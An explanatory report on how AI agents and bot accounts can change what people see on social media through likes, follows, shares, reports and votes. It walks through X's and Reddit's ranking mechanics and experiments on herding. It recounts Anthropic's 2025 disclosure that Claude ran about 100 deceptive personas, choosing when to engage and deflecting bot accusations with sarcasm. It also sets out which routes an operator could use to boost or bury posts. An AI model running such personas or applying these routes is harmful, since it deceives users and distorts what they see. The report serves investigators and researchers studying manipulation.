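# How AI agents could change what people see by liking, following and sharing

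## What engagement signals are and who can supply them

Social media platforms decide what to show people partly based on which posts people like or share, how long they watch, and which accounts they follow. Software can perform the same actions, so anyone who controls enough accounts can try to change what others see without posting anything that breaks a rule. People sold likes and followers well before today's AI models existed, but their software mostly followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI model can choose whether to like a post based on its content.

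In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that an unknown operator had used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and native language. It also decided when an account would comment on, like or re-share a real user's post, which Anthropic called especially novel (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The operator kept a structured file of each persona's attributes, themes and past engagement so that the account behaved consistently over time and across both platforms. Personas were instructed to reply with humour or sarcasm if another user accused them of being bots. Anthropic believed that a commercial service ran the accounts for clients in several countries, which it called "influence-as-a-service", and identified at least four campaigns. Among other things, they promoted the United Arab Emirates as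 a place to do business, criticised European regulation and supported political figures in Kenya.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That number measures the operation's output, but not how many of those users noticed, how many other people saw a post because a persona had liked it, or whether anyone came to think differently. According to an article on the security site CISO2CISO, Anthropic said that nothing the operation produced went viral, but added that the operator wanted sustained engagement rather than virality. The lack of a viral post is therefore weak evidence that the operation failed. Anthropic did not establish who was behind the work, although it found the campaigns consistent with those of state-affiliated actors.

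### Signals, proxies, ranking and exposure

An engagement signal is an action on a post or account that a platform records and can use in ranking, such as a like, follow, share, view, vote or report. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, defines engagement more narrowly. It counts only actions on an item, including continuous ones such as watch time, and classes following an account or reporting a post as "user controls". The wider definition is more useful to an investigator because an operator's accounts can follow and report as easily as they can like.

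A platform would like to know whether a post was worth the reader's time, but it has no direct record of that. It relies instead on an engagement proxy, a quantity it can measure, such as likes or watch time. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) models this relationship mathematically. It treats value to the user as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, and clicks, likes and shares as evidence about it. To estimate value from this evidence, the method needs one robust signal, an action for which the analyst already knows P(value | signal), the probability that a user who took that action valued the item. The researchers applied the model to millions of Twitter users.

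Fake engagement lowers the probability that a like came from a reader who valued the post. Suppose that probability is 80% for likes from ordinary readers. If half the likes on a post come from accounts that like whatever a client pays for, with no reader behind them, the probability for a randomly chosen like on that post drops to 40%. A formula that still uses 80% will overrate the post.

Ranking is the order in which a platform shows posts, accounts or products. Exposure is how many real people the platform shows an item to, and how prominently. Exposure differs from a video's view count because the count can also rise when automated accounts load the page.

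Signals also influence readers directly. *Beyond Likes* (2025) describes how people use visible counts to gauge what others think and treat them as social validation. An inflated count on a post may therefore matter even on a platform whose ranking ignores it.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, the estimated probability that a given user will click on, like or reply to a given item. Data for these predictions are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, because users produce them in every session. Surveys provide far less data, because a platform asks only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of what they see. It then has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at about 0.2.

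Engagement carries some information about what people want, or at least about what brings them back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram ran experiments that gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, those users' time on the platform fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological test group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Time spent is a poor measure of benefit, though, and these comparisons set a simple feed against a full ranking system that includes much besides engagement predictions, so the differences can't be attributed to those predictions alone.

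Some signals are better than others at predicting whether a user will return. When YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks dropped at first and retention later rose. The workshop's participants generally found that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions were better predictors, such as a long comment rather than a short one, or a bookmark rather than a glance.

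Engagement fails as a proxy in some known cases. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with the very highest reach were more likely than average to be called "bad for the world" by users, and less likely to be called good. Between 60% and 80% of the most-viewed links and posts that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, for instance because the account behind them was anonymous or had copied its material. Platforms know this, and most give substantial weight to separate quality scores.

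A small fraction of users commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform. Where few people engage, a manipulator can supply a large part of a post's engagement with a modest number of actions, at least if the post would otherwise have drawn little notice. How much this changes the post's ranking depends on the platform and on what it filters out.

### Writing a message and amplifying someone else's

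A moderator can read and judge a message that an operator writes, but an operator who only amplifies leaves just a like or a share on someone else's post. The person who wrote that post may be a sincere citizen with a lawful opinion who doesn't know the support is artificial. Removing the post would punish the wrong person, and it may contain nothing that warrants removal.

Operators usually both post messages and add engagement. The 2025 personas wrote comments as well as liking and re-sharing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform aimed at Malaysian voters that combined about a thousand metric-inflating accounts with a fake news site. A comment carries its own message and also adds to the recorded engagement of the post above it, so an account that argues with a politician under the politician's own post may help spread that post.

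### Who supplies the engagement

Coordinated engagement is a set of signals that several accounts give to the same targets under a common plan, whether the accounts are genuine or fake. Fake engagement comes from accounts that misrepresent who controls them or why they act. For example, a fan club that openly asks its members to share a new song produces engagement that is coordinated but not fake.

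Some suppliers are people, such as paid clickers, who earn small sums for liking, following or watching on request. People also form like-trading groups, in which they agree to engage with one another's posts, often because each hopes to be ranked as more popular. The people in both groups can be using accounts in their own names, but they misrepresent why they liked a post.

Other suppliers use automated accounts, where software chooses or carries out the actions. The simplest are scripted bots, which repeat fixed instructions. Much of the trade runs through online shops. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought from ten of them for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, as described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). The shops sell standard packages, such as 100 likes or 1,000 views, at low prices. The bots in this market mostly promote nonpolitical material,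 such as cryptocurrency scams and advertising, but the share of political material has grown from year to year.

The operator of a phone farm runs accounts on large numbers of real smartphones, so the platform receives traffic from ordinary devices rather than a server. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, offered to orchestrate actions on thousands of accounts for clients through physical devices, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. A hacker later gained control of more than 1,000 of its phones, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*.

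AI agents are the newest suppliers of engagement signals. An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Operators can combine agents with older methods such as phone farms, because a phone farm determines what device an account appears to use and an agent determines what the account does. In the 2025 case, Claude chose the actions and other software presumably performed the clicks.

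### What an agent adds to a script

A script that likes every post with a politician's campaign hashtag will also like posts that use the hashtag to mock the politician. An AI agent working for the same client reads each post first and judges whether spreading it would help the client. It then likes the post, shares it, replies, follows the author, or does nothing. It can later check the results and adjust. Operators could always hire people to make these judgements, but they had to pay them for every hour of work.

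Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include a comparison by Cyabra, a firm that analyses fake accounts, between bots from 2018–2023 and more recent ones. The older bots repeated themselves, engaged in predictable ways and linked mostly to one another. Many newer ones post less, use fewer hashtags and leave comments that fit the context under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have a real audience. Cyabra attributes the change to AI-enabled automation. The evidence for the change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for its cause, because outside observers can see what an account did but have to infer what controlled it.

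Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe where this could lead. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- its agents keep lasting identities and a memory;
- they pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's responses;
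- they need little human oversight;
- they can work across several platforms.

The paper contrasts this with earlier campaigns, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to get algorithms to show their posts to more people. It also says that a swarm can like posts to make a narrative seem widely supported.

The 2025 operation partly fits the definition. Its persistent personas had records of their past engagement, pursued common political aims in varied voices, and operated on two platforms. The evidence for real-time adaptation is weaker, because the operator could track and update each persona's engagement history, but this doesn't show that Claude changed its choices in response to what worked. It is also unclear how closely people supervised the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues present many of the harms they describe as conditional, and one campaign that meets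 some of their criteria doesn't show that full swarms are already operating.

### Four questions to keep apart

Someone who discovers such accounts has four separate questions to answer. Evidence on one of them seldom settles another.

- Did ranking change? A count of suspicious likes cannot answer this, because the platform may have discounted them. The answer needs a comparison between the order with the added signals and the order without them.
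- Did real people see something different? A post can climb from nine-hundredth place to four-hundredth and still reach nobody. The reverse happens as well, when readers meet an inflated count or a planted comment on a post whose rank never moved.
- Did it harm anyone? Exposure alone does not establish harm. During the 2016 Twitter operation of the Russian Internet Research Agency, a state-backed group, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and Schroeder and colleagues report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout can miss.
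- Who did it? The operator of the accounts, the client who paid and the beneficiary, whose exposure rises, may be three different parties. Bots in the NATO centre's sample followed the Facebook accounts of Indian politicians, and that fact alone does not show that any of those politicians bought followers.

Platforms and AI companies also hold different evidence. A platform has the ranking logs and usually notices an operation once its content is circulating. An AI company may see the planning earlier, in the requests an operator sends to its model. But Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an operation once it is live, and then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. In the 2025 case, Anthropic could describe how Claude chose actions for the personas, but determining whether those actions changed anyone's feed would have required records from Facebook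 and X.

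## Tracing how a like, follow or share becomes exposure

The effect of a bought like on a post depends first on how the platform ranks posts. Some platforms use a formula that counts votes or likes, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate how much an extra vote changes a post's score. Others use a model that predicts what each viewer will do with each post. On those platforms, an extra like matters only if it changes a prediction, helps bring the post into the pool that the model scores, or influences readers directly.

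### Ranking by counts

On Reddit, users submit posts to topic forums called subreddits and vote them up or down. Reddit published code, under a copyright notice for 2006–2014, that calculates a "hot" score for each post. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, *Deriving the Reddit Formula* simplifies the calculation to:

hot score = log10(U − D) + (A − B) / 45,000

U and D are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes. A is the time of submission in seconds, and B is a fixed starting point in December 2005.

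The logarithm rises by one whenever net votes grow tenfold. The time term rises by one for every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours). A post that goes from 10 to 100 net votes therefore gains as much as if its author had submitted it 12.5 hours later. Going from 100 to 1,000 brings the same gain but takes another 900 net votes instead of 90.

Added votes therefore help a post most when it has few. Going from 10 to 20 net votes raises a post's score as much as being posted about 3 hours and 46 minutes later would. For a post with 1,000 net votes, ten more have the same effect as being posted just over three minutes later. The formula doesn't account for when votes arrive, but early votes still help more because newer posts keep entering with a higher time term. Votes in the first hours lift a post while it can still reach readers who might add their own.

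Single votes can matter even more when a site sets a minimum score. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, a 2015 study of Reddit and Hacker News, notes that Hacker News, a technology forum, ranked articles by upvotes and age but included them in its top ranking only if they scored above a certain level. One or two votes could decide whether an article just below that level appeared there.

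The hot formula is now mainly a teaching example. The 2015 study reports that Reddit used it within subreddits, while the front page already used something more complex. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) audited r/popular, a feed that draws on many subreddits, and found that total comments, recent comments and recent votes were the strongest predictors of a post staying near the top. With other factors held constant, posts with a higher total score had lower odds of staying, perhaps because of an influence the researchers could not observe. These are correlations, and a post near the top also collects more comments because more people see it.

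### Ranking by prediction

X's default feed, For You, works on a different principle. In the documentation of its published code, X (2026) describes these steps:

1. X gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and one called Phoenix searches for suitable posts from everyone else.
2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted.
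3. A model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister business xAI, estimates the probability that this viewer will take each of several actions on each post, such as liking, replying to or reporting it.
4. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. X adjusts the scores, for instance to limit repeated posts by one author, selects the highest and runs a last check for spam, violence and the like.

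*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the code as X updated it in August 2026, reports that the system considers a few thousand candidate posts per request and makes about sixty predictions about each. Thirty-five posts reach the feed.

X changes the weights from time to time. In 2023 a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, recount. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. In August 2026 X added new weights to its official repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copied them out, and the main ones are:

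| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20.0 |
| Replying | 5.0 |
| Quoting | 5.0 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5.0 |
| Following the author | 4.0 |
| Reposting | 1.0 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234.0 |

A comment in the code explains that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Copying a link has a high weight partly because few people do it, and without a large multiplier its low probability would barely affect the score.

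Suppose X is ranking two posts for a viewer who follows both authors. The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out all other actions to keep the sum short.

| Action | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Repost | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 0.025 | 2% | 0.100 |
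| Copy link | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | 0.05% | −0.117 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | 0.048 | | 0.157 |

Post B scores more than three times as high as post A, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like A. A small risk of a report lowers A's score by more than its predicted likes raise it.

This calculation doesn't use the number of likes either post has received. An operator could add 10,000 likes to post A, and its score would stay at 0.048 as long as the predictions for this viewer stayed the same. If the added likes led the model to raise the predicted chance of a like from 20% to 25%, the score would rise by 0.025. That chance would have to reach about 42% for A to overtake B if no other prediction changed.

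Commentators often misread the weights as exchange rates between actions that people have already taken. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, for example, comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the claim and points to a long comment in X's code that explains the error. *X published the real rules of reach* stresses that X predicts actions and does not count them, but still says that one report "outweighs a big pile of likes". An analyst who multiplies a campaign's likes by 0.5 to estimate its effect makes the same mistake.

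The exact weights may also matter less than the attention they get suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation, using 40 million election-related posts from 2024. Among real posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to unreliable sites, and 46.4% for posts linking to mainstream news. Because X adds up the terms in a post's score, a high predicted chance of likes and reposts can make up for a low chance of replies, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility".

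Li and Gao then tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them increased the unreliable group's relative exposure. The August 2026 weights had no statistically detectable effect on that exposure and left the order of posts almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.995). Changing the form of the rule had a larger effect. When they scaled down a post's whole score if its predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold, the unreliable group's share of exposure fell by up to about 8%.

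The simulated ranker used 18 features, while X's used several thousand, and it did not learn from the engagement produced in the simulation. The study therefore does not show what happens when fake likes enter a model's training data. It does suggest that someone assessing a campaign on X should worry less about the weights than about whether the campaign could change the predictions.

### How outside engagement can still enter

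An operator's accounts can affect a feed like X's by several routes. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

The way follows and reposts lead to exposure is documented. Thunder stores original posts, reposts and replies, and supplies them to the followers of the accounts that made them. An automated account can therefore add someone else's post to its real followers' candidates by reposting it. The post still has to score well, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X multiplies the score of a repost or reply by 0.75, even when the viewer follows the account it comes from. A repost by an account that only other automated accounts follow reaches no real person this way.

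An operator benefits more when a real person follows its persona, because the persona's posts then become regular candidates for that person's feed. The persona's original posts also avoid the 0.75 discount and 26 visibility checks that X applies to posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. If the two accounts follow each other, X raises the reply weight for the persona's original posts from 5 to 20, so a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.40 to a post's score instead of 0.10. This gives operators a reason to run personas that befriend people before promoting anything.

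The effect of follows between automated accounts is less certain. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a reputation score in X's 2025 code that rises when an account's followers have many followers of their own. The ranking model received this score as an input, but the code does not show how much difference it made.

To find posts from strangers, Phoenix turns each viewer and each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the viewer's. X documents that a viewer's engagement history shapes the viewer's embedding. An automated account that likes posts about cryptocurrency will therefore change its own feed, which is of no use to its operator. Many such likes could plausibly also shift a post's embedding and so bring the post to real viewers, but X's description does not establish this.

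The 2023 code offered a more direct path to exposure. A post from a stranger usually needed "social proof", meaning that someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author. A persona with real followers could have provided that with a single like.

**Whether X's ranking model uses like counts is contested.** X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that its model learns what is relevant from users' engagement histories. The same document lists engagement counts among the data the system fetches for each candidate post. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, reads the code as passing these counts to the ranking model, so a post might get different predictions at 100 likes and at 500. However, X may fetch the counts only for another part of the system.

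Like counts had some role in X's 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer found that it looked up one measure of the match between viewer and post only if the post had at least nine likes. A few bought likes could take an obscure post past that threshold, but that would help only if the measure then favoured the post. The August 2026 code also has an optional mode, off by default, that picks little-seen posts for a trial in the feed partly by their like rates. If X turned it on, a few early likes could matter much more.

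**Automated accounts could plausibly affect exposure through training data.** *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, explains that the model learned during training that posts with many likes, replies or reposts may interest other people. If X leaves the actions of automated accounts in its training data, the model could learn to overrate the posts those accounts favour. How well X removes such actions is unknown. The model also makes separate predictions for each viewer, so likes from accounts that don't resemble any real audience may mostly affect its predictions for those accounts. An operator whose personas behave like a particular group of real users would have a better chance of influencing what that group sees.

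**Inflated visible counts could plausibly increase a post's exposure.** Readers who take a high count as social validation may like or share the post themselves. Their engagement would be real, and the ranking model would treat it that way. This could happen even if the ranking system had no flaws, so a platform could not prevent it by improving its predictions. Experiments that add votes or likes could measure how strongly readers on X respond to inflated counts.

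### Mutes, blocks and reports

An attacker can also use accounts to bury a post, and a downvote costs no more than an upvote. Under Reddit's hot formula, 90 downvotes on a post with 100 net votes leave it with 10, which lowers its ranking as much as if it had been posted 12.5 hours earlier.

When someone on X mutes or blocks an account, its posts disappear from that person's feed. Other viewers' feeds change only if the model starts to predict that they would also mute, block or report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says that the formula subtracts no fixed amount per report. It adds that coordinated reports could still have an effect through training, moderation or safety systems, so the code does not show that mass reporting is harmless.

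Because the weights are large, small errors in these predictions can change how posts rank. In the example above, post B had a 0.01% chance of a report. If a campaign of false reports led the model to raise that to 0.06%, B would lose 0.117 points and fall below post A. When a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, X also compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive balance.

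X has good reasons to keep negative feedback signals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in 2023, because it gives people a way to improve their own feeds. Ignoring reports would also make a platform easier to flood with spam. But if a platform reacts strongly to reports, a coordinated group can use them to suppress a lawful post without writing anything.

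### What Facebook documents

Facebook also uses predictions to rank posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists several, including how long a user will look at a post. Facebook temporarily lowers the ranking scores of a post and others like it when a user clicks "Show less", and raises them when a user clicks "Show more".

Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* lists a comment's general popularity as one factor in which comments a user sees first. If Meta measures popularity by reactions, a group of accounts could like a persona's comment to move it above those of ordinary readers. This could help operations like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025, whose personas both commented and liked on Facebook.

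Nobody outside Meta can repeat for Facebook the calculation shown for X in the table above. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code.

### What the published code can settle

The code that X has published leaves out much of what decides a post's rank. For their 2026 audit, Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000-line repository that X last updated in September 2025 to find out exactly what was missing. They did not analyse the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, so their findings do not describe the August 2026 weights or the model that uses them.

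Their method, which they call a "backwards walk", starts from the code that assembles the feed a user sees. From there they followed each decision back to the components and data behind it. They used X's public statements only to choose what to inspect, and set aside any code that the current feed no longer reached. They then placed each component in one of four classes:

- **Class I, fully inspectable.** The repository contains both the logic and its settings. An example is the rule that dropped posts more than 48 hours old.
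- **Class II, parameter-dependent.** The logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. The discount on posts from strangers is in this class: the code gives 0.75 as a default, which X could override.
- **Class III, interface only.** The code calls a service whose workings X has not published. The ranking model belongs here, as do the labels that Grok attaches to posts, such as "spam" and "low quality".
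- **Class IV, opaque.** The code mentions a component by name and nothing more, as with an internal list of "evergreen" content that gets extra routes into feeds.

Bekavac and Mayer recorded 13 dead-ends, where running code depended on something that X had left out. These included the ranking model, Grok's prompts and the switches that determine which components run. Another dead-end was the real values of the ranking model's 30 weights, since the public code set all of them to zero. A reader could see that X predicted replies and reports but could not tell how much either counted.

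In 2023 X multiplied the scores of paying, "verified" authors by four for viewers who followed them and by two for others. By 2025 X had deleted these boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. Without checking for abandoned code, Bekavac and Mayer would have mistaken 36 references to missing settings in it for dead-ends. Someone who searches the repository for a suspicious line and publishes it may be describing a mechanism that X stopped using years ago.

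X's August 2026 release included the weights for the newer system, filling a gap the audit had found in the older one. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live model's trained values, the store of follow links and the way X builds a viewer's action history as still missing. The trained values matter most here because they determine how an extra like would change a prediction.

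Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The May 2026 release included a small trained version of the model. An analyst could check some of the routes above by changing one input and seeing how the output changes. Results from the small model might not hold for the live one, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

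A new tool from X may be more useful than the code for investigating an individual case. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts over the past calendar month. A politician who suspects that mass reporting has reduced a post's reach could check this file first. The file does not show who sent the reports, and even if it lists no label, the ranker's predictions may have changed.

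Published code is useful for ruling out claims. It shows that X's scoring formula does not deduct a set amount for each report, and that a follow from a real person changes how X treats an account's posts. It cannot show how many added likes would move a post from hundredth place to tenth, or whether added likes would move it at all. To find out, a researcher has to add engagement to randomly chosen posts and compare them with posts left alone. The code helps in designing such a test. For example, X can reuse a viewer's scored candidate posts for three minutes, so a researcher who adds likes and refreshes immediately may see no change even if the likes have an effect.

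## Testing whether added engagement changes ranking and behaviour

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of added engagement by giving votes to randomly chosen posts, falsifying download counts and buying likes from online shops. Extra votes and false counts changed how later users behaved. Their effect on ranking is less clear, because few of the studies recorded where an item ranked or how many real people saw it.

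Most of the strongest experiments date from 2006 to 2016 and took place on sites that have since changed or closed. They are still the best causal evidence on herding, or choosing something mainly because other people have chosen it. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the claque, a group hired to applaud or heckle at a theatre, as an old example of people exploiting herding. But following the crowd is often sensible. A visitor to an unfamiliar city learns something from seeing a full restaurant, and a like count can be useful in the same way if the likes are genuine.

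### What a good test needs

According to The Next Web (2017), a publicity firm called Hack PR bought upvotes for a Reddit post, which became the most popular article on the r/politics forum. Within days, more than 50 media outlets had covered the story. But the firm had also sent the link to over 20,000 media contacts, and journalists might have liked the story anyway, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much the votes contributed.

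A good test compares posts that received added engagement with similar posts that did not. The researcher has to choose the boosted posts at random, because operators tend to boost posts they expect to do well, and those posts would beat the average even if the added engagement did nothing.

To test for a change in exposure, the researcher then has to record each post's position or the number of real people who viewed it. A final like count is a weaker measure, since it can rise either because more people see the post or because the visible count makes those who see it more likely to like it.

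Researchers also have to subtract the engagement they added. Suppose posts that received ten extra likes finish with 52 on average, and untouched posts finish with 40. The gap is 12 likes, but ten of them are the researcher's own, so the boost attracted only two more from other people. If the platform deleted some of the ten, the researcher has to subtract only those that remained. Bought views cause more trouble because they inflate the view count, which would otherwise measure exposure.

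Small tests can miss even large effects, because a few posts get most of the engagement. A common rule of thumb for the number of posts needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (s / d)²

Here, s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. With n posts per group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation were five times the average, detecting an 11% rise would take about 33,000 posts per group. With 100 posts per group, the test could reliably detect only a rise of 200% (a tripling) or more.

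Posts also compete for places on the page. If a boosted post pushes an untouched one down, the gap between them overstates the benefit of the boost. This matters little when a researcher boosts a few posts among many thousands, but it can distort a test in a small forum.

### Adding one vote on a live site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested herding on a social news site where users rated each other's comments. Of 101,281 comments, the researchers randomly gave 4,049 an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone. According to Glenski and Weninger's *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), the site ordered comments by recency, not popularity. The extra vote therefore changed a comment's score but not its place on the page.

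In one experiment, the first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on the ratings it happened to get first. The experiment did not test ranking, but it shows that an inflated count can influence people even where ranking ignores it.

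Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect the order of posts. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program looked up the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. It voted either immediately or after a random delay of up to an hour. The sample included 93,019 posts, about 31,000 in each group. The program recorded each post's score four days later, and the researchers removed their own vote before comparing the groups.

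To hinder spammers, Reddit was altering the upvote and downvote totals it displayed at the time. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier paper on the same post experiment, explains that Reddit vouched for the accuracy of the score, which is the difference between the two totals. The researchers could therefore rely on the score but not on the separate totals.

Glenski and Weninger also ran the experiment on 96,486 comments, each time choosing the newest comment under a post that was quickly gaining popularity. The table compares each treated group with the untouched one.

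| Treatment | Average final score | Chance of a score of 2,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.02% | +24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.15% | no clear change |
| Upvote on a comment | no significant rise | little change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% | −46.6% |

Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, whichever group they were in. A single upvote therefore did little for a typical post, but it raised the chance of a high score. The 24.6% is a relative increase in a small probability. The effect also varied by forum. An upvote made a significant difference in 22% of the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the sample.

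Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. An upvote moves a post up, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. This is plausible, but they did not record the posts' positions. Readers may also have reacted to the higher score itself (herding), as readers did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. The Reddit experiment shows that one vote led to more votes from other people, but not how much of the increase came from ranking and how much from herding.

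The two studies disagree about downvotes, and the way each site displayed comments may explain why. The site in Muchnik and colleagues' study did not move a comment down for a low rating, so later readers still saw it and could correct the rating. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that in long threads a single downvote could push a comment out of sight. If so, later readers would not see the comment and could not correct its score. An attacker may therefore find it easier to bury a comment where votes affect its ranking than where they only change its displayed score.

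Timing mattered less than Glenski and Weninger expected. For posts, votes delayed by up to an hour had about the same effect as immediate ones. An hour is short compared with the 12.5-hour scale in Reddit's published formula, so this result doesn't show that a vote cast the next day would have worked as well. For comments, an upvote delayed by an hour had no detectable effect.

Researchers have also tried to change how posts rank on Reddit, though without a random control group. Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts* describes a project funded by the broadcaster Radio Free Asia. The team easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security forum, so there at least the outcome was the posts' position. They had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, but their downvotes still lowered some posts' scores, in one case from 70 to 30. The r/netsec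 posts might have risen without help, but the difference between the forums is consistent with ranking by vote counts, since a few votes matter most where posts have few.

*Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) also studied visibility rather than herding, and compared political threads with apolitical ones.

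### False popularity in a music market

On a live site, a post has only one history, so nobody can see how it would have done if different people had voted first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a site that ran several histories side by side. The experiments are usually called Music Lab, after the site.

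The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In one version, every participant saw the songs in a random order, so a high download count could influence people's choices but not a song's position. In the other, the most downloaded song came first, so both herding and ranking could influence people's choices.

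The study measured a song's success by its market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. To measure how unpredictable success was, it took the gap in a song's share between every pair of worlds and averaged the gaps:

u = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all pairs of worlds

If a song had 2% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 7% in a third, the gaps would be 1, 5 and 4 percentage points, and u, their average, would be about 3.3 points. Some gaps would arise by chance even if people chose independently, so the researchers compared u with the gaps between random halves of the group that saw no download counts.

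In both versions, visible counts made success less predictable and concentrated downloads on fewer songs. Both effects were stronger when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. The page layout also changed between versions, from a three-column grid to a single list, so comparing them does not exactly isolate the effect of ranking.

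The counts in those two experiments were real, and the early leads arose by chance. Salganik and Watts tested false counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They let the songs build up real downloads, then reversed the counts in some worlds, so that the least popular song was given the most popular song's count, the second least popular was given the second most popular's, and so on. New participants then chose among the songs as before.

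Most songs that the researchers had moved up attracted more downloads than they would have otherwise, and most that they had moved down attracted fewer. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, so the overall ranking did not stay inverted. People also downloaded fewer songs in the inverted worlds, which suggests that false counts made it harder for them to find music they liked.

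*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that when an inferior option gets ahead, a better one can still catch up if enough people choose it on its merits. The paper disputes the view that early choices decide the outcome, even though each person who copies the crowd adds to the lead and gives the next person more reason to follow.

This recovery takes time, and people have to keep coming across the better option. Music Lab showed every participant all 48 songs, so anyone could scroll to the bottom and find a good one. A social media feed shows a tiny fraction of what is available and soon drops old posts. A good post that loses its place to a boosted one may disappear before enough readers have found it. Products and accounts last longer, so they have more time to recover from a poor start.

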